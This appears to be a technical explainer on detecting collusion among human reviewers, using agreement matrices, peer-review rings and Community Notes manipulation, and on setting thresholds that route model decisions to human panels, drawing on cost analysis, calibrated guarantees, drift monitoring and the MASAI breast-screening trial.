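Hard cases can produce all 30 shared errors. Suppose 60 of the 500 listings are so deceptive that each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of getting them wrong, while each gets only 8 of the other 440 wrong. Each reviewer still makes about 50 errors. Their errors overlap on about 60 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29 of the deceptive listings and almost none of the others.

The analyst can check this by comparing each of the two with a third reviewer. The third reviewer will share about 30 errors with each of them if the listings caused the errors, but only about 5 if the two are colluding.

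Common training is harder to rule out because it affects only some reviewers. Two people who learned the rule on knives from the same mistaken trainer will share errors that their colleagues don't make. Those errors should involve knives from any seller, whereas colluders' errors should favour particular sellers. Reviewers who consult the same language model will also share its errors, probably across many unrelated sellers.

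People with common interests may also choose the same cases. On Community Notes, users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that raters concentrate on far fewer note authors than would be expected by chance. The raters may be loyal to those authors, or just interested in the topics the authors write about.

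### The Dawid–Skene model

Usually nobody knows the right answers. Majority voting is the simplest substitute, but it gives a careless reviewer the same weight as a careful one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the move from majority voting to probabilistic models as a milestone, and the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 is among the most influential of these. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

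The model describes each reviewer m by a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. Its entries, h_m(k | c), give the chance that the reviewer chooses label k when the correct label is c. If π_c is the share of cases whose correct label is c, then the probability that a particular case belongs to c is proportional to

π_c × h_1(k_1 | c) × h_2(k_2 | c) × … × h_M(k_M | c),

where k_1 to k_M are the labels that the M reviewers gave it.

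For example, suppose 10% of listings are violations. One reviewer removes 90% of violations and 1% of acceptable listings, while two weaker reviewers each remove 60% of violations and 10% of acceptable listings. If the strong reviewer removes a listing and the other two keep it, the odds that it is a violation are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.01) × (0.4 / 0.9)² = 1.98,

or a probability of 66%. The model therefore sides with the strong reviewer against the majority.

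To estimate the confusion matrices without an answer key, software starts with the majority labels and calculates how often each reviewer departs from them. It then uses those error rates to re-estimate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the same alternation between images and workers. The starting labels matter because the procedure finds a solution that small adjustments can't improve, which may not be the best one.

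Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if reviewers make their errors independently, given the correct label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls the model a simplified version of reality that has nevertheless proved very useful. Collusion breaks the independence assumption. If two of three reviewers always give the same label, the software can fit the data perfectly by treating their label as correct and counting every disagreement as the third reviewer's error. The colluders then get perfect scores, and the honest reviewer appears unreliable.

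Even without collusion, a reliable reviewer can seem unreliable when reviewers have few cases in common. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a reliable annotator who shares cases with only five others. If three of those five are very unreliable, the good annotator will seem doubtful too.

### Finding colluders in the agreement matrix

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the independence assumption to find the people who violate it. The idea is easiest to see with two labels and reviewers who are equally accurate on both. If two independent reviewers have accuracies p and q, their agreement rate a satisfies

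2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Suppose reviewers A, B, C and D have accuracies of 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, which the analyst doesn't know. The analyst does know that A and B agree on 86% of listings, C and D on 74%, and A and D on 77%. Converting each rate to 2a − 1 gives 0.72, 0.48 and 0.54. The value for B and C should therefore be

0.72 × 0.48 / 0.54 = 0.64,

which means they should agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 92%, as the pair with 30 shared errors did, they agree 10 points too often. With 500 listings, the prediction has a margin of error of about 5 points. The calculation needs no correct labels. It also makes some allowance for hard cases, because listings that mislead everyone raise agreement in all the pairs, including those used for the prediction.

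With K labels and full confusion matrices, the expected agreement between honest reviewers m and n is

a_mn = Σ_c π_c Σ_k h_m(k | c) h_n(k | c).

Each reviewer contributes at most K² numbers, so four are enough when there are two labels. A table of agreement rates for a hundred honest reviewers has 4,950 different pairs, but it has a simple structure called low rank, because a few numbers per reviewer reproduce all of them. The diagonal is an exception. Reviewers always agree with themselves, whereas the formula would give 82% for someone who is 90% accurate. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore write the honest reviewers' matrix as a low-rank part plus a diagonal part:

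Σ = VᵀV + D.

Here each column of V holds one reviewer's numbers, and D corrects the diagonal. Colluders' agreement with honest reviewers still fits the low-rank pattern, but their agreement with each other may not. The method separates the two parts of the observed matrix, then sorts the reviewers into two groups by how well their columns fit a common pattern.

The matrix doesn't show which group is honest, so Traganitis and Giannakis offer two ways to decide. One assumes the larger group is honest, and the other picks the group that contains a reviewer the team already trusts. They then combine the suspect group's answers into a single vote instead of discarding them.

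The method requires honest reviewers to make independent errors and do better than random guessing. It also requires more than K² honest reviewers, where K is the number of labels, so at least 5 for two labels and 26 for five. Colluders may coordinate in any way, provided they don't base their answers on those of honest reviewers.

### How well the matrix method worked

In the main simulation, 60 reviewers chose among three labels for 5,000 items. Each reviewer labelled a random fifth of the items, so any two reviewers had about 200 items in common. The colluders all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest.

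The accuracy of the Dawid–Skene labels quickly fell to 50% as colluders were added. Majority voting stayed more accurate until colluders made up half the pool. The matrix method identified the colluders almost perfectly as their numbers grew. The version that assumed an honest majority was the most accurate until colluders reached half the pool, and the version with one trusted reviewer outperformed the alternatives for most shares of colluders.

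Colluders were harder to find when they made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they did not coordinate on. When these colluders made up 30% of the pool and coordinated on only a small share of items, the method put all the reviewers in one group and so detected no colluders.

Traganitis and Giannakis also added simulated colluders to six real datasets with between 39 and 269 annotators. The results were broadly similar, though accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of the annotators colluded. None of the experiments involved real colluders, and on the real datasets the simulated ones coordinated on 50% or 90% of items, whereas the pact at the marketplace involves 1% of listings. The method looks promising against people who corrupt a whole dataset, but it would probably miss reviewers who protect a few friends and otherwise do their jobs.

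### Collusion in peer review

Reviewers also collude at computer-science conferences. Many are authors themselves, and they bid on the papers they would like to review. Software assigns papers using the bids and how closely each paper matches the reviewer's own work. Members of a collusion ring bid on each other's papers and give them good reviews.

In an August letter to its community, AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, said it had received reports and supporting evidence of people coordinating bids elsewhere. It banned assignments in which two authors bid on and review each other's papers, at least in the main assignment rounds. It also made other reciprocal assignments less likely and said its committee would check any that remained for anomalous or unsupported scores. AAAI acknowledged that such pairs can arise naturally in narrow fields.

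Bids alone are poor evidence for the same reason. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted simulated rings in two sets of bids, one mostly real and the other synthetic. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best detection algorithm overlapped with the planted ring by only 31% on average. A list of ten names that included five of the colluders would score 33%, because five of the fifteen people who were flagged or colluding would be both. Colluders who escaped every algorithm could still get assigned to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

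The algorithms look for groups with unusually dense bidding, but honest specialists in a small field form such groups too. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) suggests analysing the text of reviews alongside the bids.

Scores may reveal collusion better than bids do. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences with 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers played by a language model. Each conference was run twice, once with honest reviewers and once with some of the same reviewers colluding in a ring. Colluding more than doubled the share of targeted papers that ring members got to review. They scored those papers about two points higher on a 10-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did. The effects on the conference as a whole were modest, so an average over all reviews would have shown little.

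The two-point gap depends partly on how the language model interpreted its instructions to promote the target papers, and real colluders may be more restrained. Comparing reviewers on the same paper is still a sensible check because it controls for the paper's quality. Zhou and colleagues also found that shared expertise can look like collusion in the bids, and they think such signals should trigger an investigation but not count as direct evidence of misconduct.

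### Requiring agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes is designed to make coordination less useful. One of its designers explains in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that an open system can't simply add up votes. X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

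Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X normally shows a note only if i_n exceeds about 0.40.

In effect, the algorithm draws a straight line through the ratings and takes its height at the middle of the viewpoint scale. Suppose 100 users at +0.5 rate a note helpful (1), and 10 users at −0.5 rate it unhelpful (0). The line's height at the middle is then 0.5. If 900 more users at +0.5 rate the note helpful, the share of helpful ratings rises from 91% to 99%, but the height at the middle is still 0.5. The actual algorithm also adjusts for generosity and shrinks its estimates slightly, but adding more users from one side still changes the result little.

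X's Community Notes algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can appear to come from opposed groups. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on X's published data without touching the live site. In the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, and a fifth is a former intern on that team.

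X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, though Selvam and colleagues say this adds little protection against accounts that have already taken up opposing positions. After their study, X began comparing each note's score with one based only on ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts.

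Coordinated raters can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When 20% of raters marked down every helpful note with a particular slant, the share of such notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%. Other notes were unaffected. A sudden drop in the share of notes that appear in one category could therefore be a warning, if the platform can categorise notes reliably.

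There is some evidence of attempts to coordinate ratings on the live site. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note lost its public status after about a day. CJR found at least twenty other such requests from this channel and another. The timing suggests the request may have contributed, but notes often lose their status without a campaign, and CJR doesn't establish how many subscribers were eligible to rate.

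The people who define the viewpoint scale are also a small group. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calculates that the most active 10% of raters supply 61.5% of the ratings.

Rewarding people for matching the consensus may make things worse. Community Notes introduced a score called Rating Impact in September 2022, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that raters with minority views then moved towards the majority. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the score may not explain the whole change. Even so, a marketplace that paid reviewers for agreeing with colleagues would give them a reason to guess what others will say.

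### When the colluders are the majority

The main objection to all these methods is that colluders determine the consensus if there are enough of them. They then win majority votes, and the Dawid–Skene procedure starts from their labels. A matrix method that treats the larger group as reliable would flag the honest reviewers instead of the colluders.

Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases with two possible outcomes, and so do two who are each wrong 90% of the time. Because the agreement rates are identical, the analyst can't distinguish these situations by collecting more agreement data and needs information from outside the comparison.

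An honest majority may not be enough to protect the verdicts. Community Notes has a filter that excludes raters who match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, it removed most bad raters when there were few of them. But when raters who consistently marked down helpful notes made up about 12% of the pool, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer excluded them, and no genuinely helpful notes got through.

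Hidden test cases add outside information, because experts have already settled the answers. They work well against reviewers who mislabel everything, even if most of the pool does so, but badly against the marketplace's pact. Only one test listing in 100 would come from the protected sellers, and one wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The team would have to build tests that resemble those sellers' listings.

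Random assignment makes it harder for colluders to reach the listings they care about. If 10 of 50 reviewers collude and can choose their own listings, they can fill any three-person panel. If software picks the panel at random, they have a majority on only 9.8% of three-person panels and 4.8% of five-person panels. But if 30 of the 50 collude, they have a majority on 65% of three-person panels and 69% of five-person panels, so a larger panel helps them.

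Random assignment is a problem for specialist work because a random reviewer may not understand the paper. Conferences can instead give each paper a mix of reviewer types. In the first phase of its 2026 conference, AAAI assigned each paper two ordinary committee members and one reciprocal reviewer, someone who reviews in return for submitting a paper. The marketplace's listings require less expertise, so assigning them at random has little downside.

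Random assignment also provides a fair test of favouritism. Suppose 60 listings from one seller go to reviewers at random. The suspected group keeps 27 of its 30, while other reviewers keep 12 of their 30. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in 10,000, and difficult listings can't explain it because both groups had the same chance of getting them. However, the test can't show whether the suspected group is too lenient or the others are too strict.

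Outside experts can settle that, and their review is the only one of these checks that still works when most reviewers are colluding on a narrow set of cases. The team should send them the disputed listings mixed with some undisputed ones, without saying who gave which label. The team still has to choose experts it can trust. The matrix experiments were set up so that the trusted reviewer was honest, but a real team could trust a colluder by mistake, and it would then take the honest reviewers for the colluders.

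### Evidence for an inquiry and proof of misconduct

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent people if collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of reviewers collude, and a test flags 90% of them along with 2% of the innocent pairs. It would flag 9 colluding pairs and about 20 innocent ones, so roughly two thirds of the flagged pairs would be innocent. Jecmen and colleagues warn that false accusations could damage reputations or lead to unfair rejections.

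An unusual number of shared errors is a good reason to look further, especially if they favour the same sellers and the pattern persists under random assignment. Proving that reviewers made a pact requires other evidence, such as messages, payments or an admission. AAAI asks people to support their reports with specific evidence that it can review confidentially, and its penalties range from rejecting papers to multi-year bans.

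The marketplace can take some precautions without proof that two flagged reviewers are acting together. It can stop putting them on the same panel, have someone else do a blind review of a sample of their past decisions, and restore or remove listings where those decisions were wrong. If the reviewers turn out to have been badly trained by the same person, they have lost nothing, and the marketplace has found a problem with its training.

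## Setting the threshold that sends a case to a human panel

The marketplace sends a listing to its human panel when the listing's score reaches the routing threshold. The score estimates how likely the model's decision is to be wrong.

Unlike the threshold for sending a case to the panel, the alarm level on a monitor applies to a whole stream of cases, or to part of it, such as one product category. When a CUSUM or an e-process reaches that level, the team can have people review a larger share of those listings until it finds the cause. The marketplace needs both thresholds because listings that the model gets wrong with high confidence score too low to reach the panel. Only the monitor can show that such listings have become more common.

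Extra review can also build up before an alarm. In one version of Li's monitor, the share of cases that get an expensive check is

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × W / A,

up to a maximum of 100%. Here π₀ is the minimum share, W is the current value of the e-process and A is its alarm level. With a minimum of 2% and an alarm level of 20, the monitor would check 51% of cases once the value reached 10. Li's expensive check was a stronger model judge, but it could be a person. This version cost 21% to 28% as much as checking every answer, compared with 43% for a constant rate of 30%. It was also slower to detect faults, and its cheapest setting missed most of them.

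### Signals that a case needs people

The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, and Texas uses it to pick out essays for human scoring, but models are often overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, compared language-model judges' choices of the better of two answers with those of a human majority. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 72% of the time. The probability it gave its own choice differed from its actual rate of agreement by 22 percentage points on average, and was usually too high. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number gave no better results.

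Jung and colleagues got a better signal by asking the same model five times. Each prompt included a few examples of one human annotator's choices, and they used the average of the five answers as the confidence score. This reduced the gap from 22 points to under 10. When they replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the gap was only 11 points, so most of the improvement on these answers came from asking repeatedly with varied prompts. The annotators' real choices mattered more on a set of text summaries, where the gap was 8 points with random choices and 4 with real ones.

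For routing, it matters most that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, because the team can use human labels to work out how often answers at each confidence level are right. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4 at random, the right one had higher confidence 64% of the time with the ordinary score and 72% with the new one. For Mistral 7B, a small model, the figure with the ordinary score was only 46%, so a panel that relied on it would have received slightly fewer mistakes than if its cases had been picked at random.

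Disagreement between models can reveal confident mistakes that only one of them makes. To use this signal, the marketplace would have to run a second model on every listing and send the panel any on which the two disagree. But different models often make the same mistakes, as an earlier section explained, so their agreement doesn't prove that a listing is acceptable.

Software can also measure how much a new listing differs from past ones. This could catch a new gadget that every model confidently keeps. But like Cao's monitor, it would miss a rule change and flag many unusual cases that aren't hard.

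The analyst can use the weekly random sample to put all of these signals on one scale. Suppose that, among listings the model classifies with the same high confidence, reviewers disagree with it on 1% of familiar ones and 9% of unfamiliar ones. If the reviewers are right, those rates are the chances that the model is wrong about such listings. A listing with no score, perhaps because the software failed, should go to people by default.

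### Cases that people must review by law

Some cases must go to people regardless of their score. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes current EU data-protection law as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. The law lists exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it is more likely to apply when the marketplace closes a trader's account than when it removes one scarf listing. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, and a reviewer who always confirms the model's answer probably wouldn't satisfy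 the law.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, apparently dropped the change.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The GDPR changes listed in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* don't include one on automated decisions, so the existing wording has probably survived in the Council's text. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, and negotiations between the institutions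 would follow. Until any change becomes law, the current Article 22 applies.

The EU's Digital Services Act bars all but the smallest platforms from using automation alone to decide complaints about moderation, so the marketplace has to involve people in every seller's appeal, however confident the model is. The EU's AI Act will usually require two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The AI part of the same legislative package, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, delayed that duty until 2 December 2027.

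### When a review is worth its cost

For the remaining cases, the team can compare the cost of a review with the cost of the errors it would prevent. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and r the share of the model's errors that the panel corrects.

An automatic decision has an expected cost of pL. Sending the case to the panel costs c plus the expected cost of errors that the panel fails to correct, which is (1 − r)pL. The panel is therefore worth using when

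c + (1 − r)pL < pL, or p > c / (rL).

Suppose a review costs the marketplace $2.50, a wrong decision costs $50 and the panel corrects 80% of errors. The threshold is 2.50 / (0.8 × 50), or 6.25%.

To find which listings are above 6.25%, the analyst can group two weeks of random samples by the model's confidence:

| Model's confidence | Listings | Disagreements with reviewers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
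| 99.9% or more | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 99.5% to 99.9% | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 99% to 99.5% | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 98% to 99% | 150 | 8 | 5.3% |
| 95% to 98% | 100 | 7 | 7.0% |
| Below 95% | 50 | 7 | 14.0% |

The rule sends the last two groups to the panel, about 19% of listings, or 3,750 a week. Narrow groups are important because half of the listings below 99% confidence are in a group with a disagreement rate of only 5.3%. Taken together, the listings below 99% have an average rate of 7.3%, which would seem to justify reviewing all of them.

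These rates are also rough. Seven disagreements in 100 listings are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 14%, so the analyst can't be sure that the group from 95% to 98% belongs above the threshold. More weeks of samples would narrow that range. A mistake here matters little, though, because reviewing a listing near the threshold costs about as much as it saves.

The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate and matters more. If a wrong decision costs $25 instead of $50, the threshold doubles to 12.5%. It also makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of decision. If leaving up a weapon listing costs $1,000, the panel should see any listing with more than a 0.3% chance of being for a weapon the model missed. If wrongly removing a scarf listing costs $20, the threshold for that decision is 15.6%.

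The simple rule leaves out the panel's own mistakes. If the panel also overturns 1% of the model's correct decisions, the threshold rises from 6.25% to 7.4%.

The share of errors that people correct can greatly change the threshold. If the panel recognises only 10% of the counterfeit handbags that the model misses, the threshold for handbags is 50%, and almost no handbag is worth sending to the panel, even though the model is often wrong about them. The marketplace would do better to spend the money on test purchases.

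### Thresholds with a guarantee

A team may instead have promised to meet a target, such as people disagreeing with no more than 5% of the model's automatic decisions. Jung and colleagues show how to choose a confidence cut-off that meets such a target with a known probability.

They start with a calibration set, a random sample of cases that people have labelled. The analyst takes the cases above a very high cut-off and counts how often people disagree with the model. If there are n cases and k disagreements, the upper bound on the true rate is the largest R for which

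P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements that would occur in n cases if the true disagreement rate were R, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If the bound is within the target, the analyst lowers the cut-off and repeats the calculation. When the bound first exceeds the target, the analyst stops and uses the previous cut-off.

Here are the results for the same 800 listings, with δ at 5%:

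| Cut-off | Listings above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 99.5% | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 98% | 650 | 18 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 750 | 25 | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| None | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.3% |

At the 99% cut-off, reviewers and the model disagreed in 10 of 500 cases, an observed rate of 2% with an upper bound of about 3.4%. This cut-off therefore meets a 5% target but not a 3% target. The analyst could lower the cut-off to 95% under the 5% target, and the model would decide 94% of the listings, compared with only half if the analyst stopped at 99.5% to meet the 3% target.

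The analyst tests six cut-offs here but doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because the order is fixed in advance. The analyst can end up with a cut-off that misses the target only by wrongly passing the first one in the order that misses it, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The guarantee and the cost rule can send different listings to the panel. The 5% target lets the model decide listings with 95% to 98% confidence, although people disagree with it on 7% of these and the cost rule would send them all to the panel. The target applies to the average over everything the model decides, so enough easy listings can offset a group with many errors. It also applies to agreement with people, who may share the model's mistakes.

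### How well the guarantee worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method on text summaries with a target of 90% agreement. They used 500 calibration cases, accepted a 10% risk of failure and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Each case went first to Mistral 7B. If that model wasn't confident enough, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 wasn't confident enough. If GPT-4 wasn't either, the case got no automatic decision.

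| Method | Runs that met the target | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 90% | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4, with the lowest cut-off whose observed rate meets the target | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Three models, with the upper bound | 90.8% | 55.7% |

Cut-offs based on the observed rate instead of the upper bound missed the target in about half of the runs, as expected when a cut-off only just meets the target in one sample. The three-model system decided nearly as many cases and met the target as often as guaranteed. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, it met the target in 91.0% of runs and decided 63.2% of cases. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions, so the system was also cheaper.

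The threshold leaves some cases without an automatic decision, and their share grows as the target rises above the model's ordinary performance. On the summaries, the share was 44%, which would be almost 9,000 listings a week at the marketplace. On the chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time, so a target of 80% was only slightly higher, and a similar system could decide about 78% of the conversations automatically.

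The cases that models leave undecided also tend to be harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels on some of the conversations. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer on the cases the models decided, compared with 82% on the cases the models left undecided. A team that measures its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary listings will therefore overestimate its panel's accuracy.

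### Why drift voids the guarantee

The upper bound is valid only if live cases come from the same population as the calibration set and the model stays the same. Suppose sellers introduce a new gadget that the model keeps with high confidence, and 60% of these listings break the rule. If they make up 5% of the listings that the model decides, the disagreement rate rises from 3.3% to

0.95 × 3.3% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.2%.

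That exceeds the 5% target, but the upper bound in the analyst's table will still be 4.6%, because the calibration set contains none of the new gadgets. The model gives them high confidence scores, so the panel won't receive them either.

A mild shift may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from a second group. The system still met the target more than 90% of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. But both groups came from the same collection of conversations, in which nobody was trying to fool the judges.

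Changes to the model can be more drastic. When Li gave a judge a stricter prompt, only 26% of its overall scores for summaries and 45% of its helpfulness scores for chatbot answers stayed exactly the same. A cut-off calibrated with the old prompt has no guarantee of working as intended with the new one.

The marketplace should therefore keep drawing its random sample from all listings, including those the model decides with high confidence. The model will have decided about 375 of the 400 listings sampled each week, and an e-process can track the disagreements among them. After an alarm, a change of rule or a new model version, the team needs a fresh calibration set. Collecting another 800 labels takes two weeks at the normal rate, and in the meantime the team can raise the cut-off to send more listings to the panel.

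### A threshold in breast screening

The best practical test of a routing threshold is MASAI, a Swedish trial of whether an AI score could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI routing or to standard double reading.

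In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Two also read the roughly 0.7% of examinations that had no score. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
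|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Examinations discussed at a meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, while the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women rose by 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). Meetings were about as common in both groups, so the drop in readings didn't come from moving work to them.

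Extra detections are less valuable if they are cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

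The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the confidence interval only just rules it out. The trial doesn't show that the procedure reduces interval cancers, but the procedure did catch 80.5% of all cancers, against 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared.

However, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the threshold, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk score and could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas at the end of each reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more alert on high-risk examinations and less prone to false alarms on the others. This makes sense for catching cancer, but it means the readings weren't an independent check on the software.

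A person also read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial is weak evidence for letting a model decide alone. Radiologists often overrode the software's extra-high-risk flag, which it gave to 1.2% of examinations. They had instructions to recall flagged women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false positives down.

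*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial's interim results, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference of about 20%. By the end of the trial, the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase.

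Even an improved model can make an old threshold obsolete. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. If a score of 10 were the threshold for a second reader, the share of those cancers seen by only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. A clinic would still have to check how many healthy women's examinations now score 10 before planning its second readings.

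*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in an earlier study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the AI score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure did better than conventional reading. It doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but it allows a fair comparison between the radiologists and the model.

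### How many people to put on a panel

Suppose each reviewer at the marketplace is right about 85% of the routed listings, and their errors are independent. The majority of three is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%.

The majority vote of five people is right 97.3% of the time. If a three-person panel costs $2.50, each label costs about $0.83, so the two extra people cost $1.67 per listing. They prevent errors on 3.4% of listings, which saves $1.71 per listing at $50 per error. Five people are barely worth the money even under ideal conditions.

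When reviewers make the same errors, the larger panel costs more than it saves. Suppose every reviewer misjudges the same 10% of routed listings, and each is still right 85% of the time overall. The majority vote of a three-person panel is then right on 89.2% of listings, that of a five-person panel is right on 89.9%, and no panel can exceed 90%. The two extra reviewers now save $0.33 but cost $1.67.

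If individual reviewers are wrong more often than right on some type of listing, a majority vote makes the result worse, as happened with the students who looked for cancerous cells. This is a likely problem for a human panel, because the software sends it deceptive or unclear cases. The analyst should measure reviewers' accuracy on routed listings by having experts label a random sample of them.

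A team can get the same accuracy with fewer labels by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If they agree, a third can't change the majority. Two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 25.5% of listings, so this takes about 2.3 labels per listing on average instead of 3. Reviewers shouldn't know whether they are first, second or third, because a third reviewer who knows the others disagreed may treat the case differently.

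### Voting, discussion and experts

Majority voting treats a missed violation and a wrongful removal as equally bad. A panel can use a different rule when one is much worse. Suppose each of three independent reviewers removes 85% of violations and 15% of acceptable listings:

| Listing comes down if | Violations removed | Acceptable listings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer votes to remove it | 99.7% | 38.6% |
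| At least two do | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| All three do | 61.4% | 0.3% |

The first rule might suit weapons, particularly if an expert then checks the removals. The last might suit decisions to close a seller's account.

Discussion helps when reviewers have noticed different things. One may recognise a photograph from a listing that the marketplace removed last month, and the others would probably change their minds once they knew. But a senior or confident reviewer can also talk the others out of a correct answer. The team should save each person's vote before the discussion starts, because the analyst needs the original votes to measure how often reviewers disagree and to detect a pair who make the same mistakes.

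In adjudication, a more skilled person decides the cases on which the first reviewers disagree, as in Meta's review of chatbot conversations. German breast screening has a similar procedure. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow.

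An expert tier can be as efficient as a large panel. Suppose an expert is right 97% of the time, even on listings that divide the first two reviewers:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Average labels per listing |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, plus a third if they disagree | 93.9% | 2.3 |
| Up to five reviewers, stopping when three agree | 97.3% | 3.5 |
| Two reviewers, plus an expert if they disagree | 97.0% | 2.3, including 0.3 from the expert |

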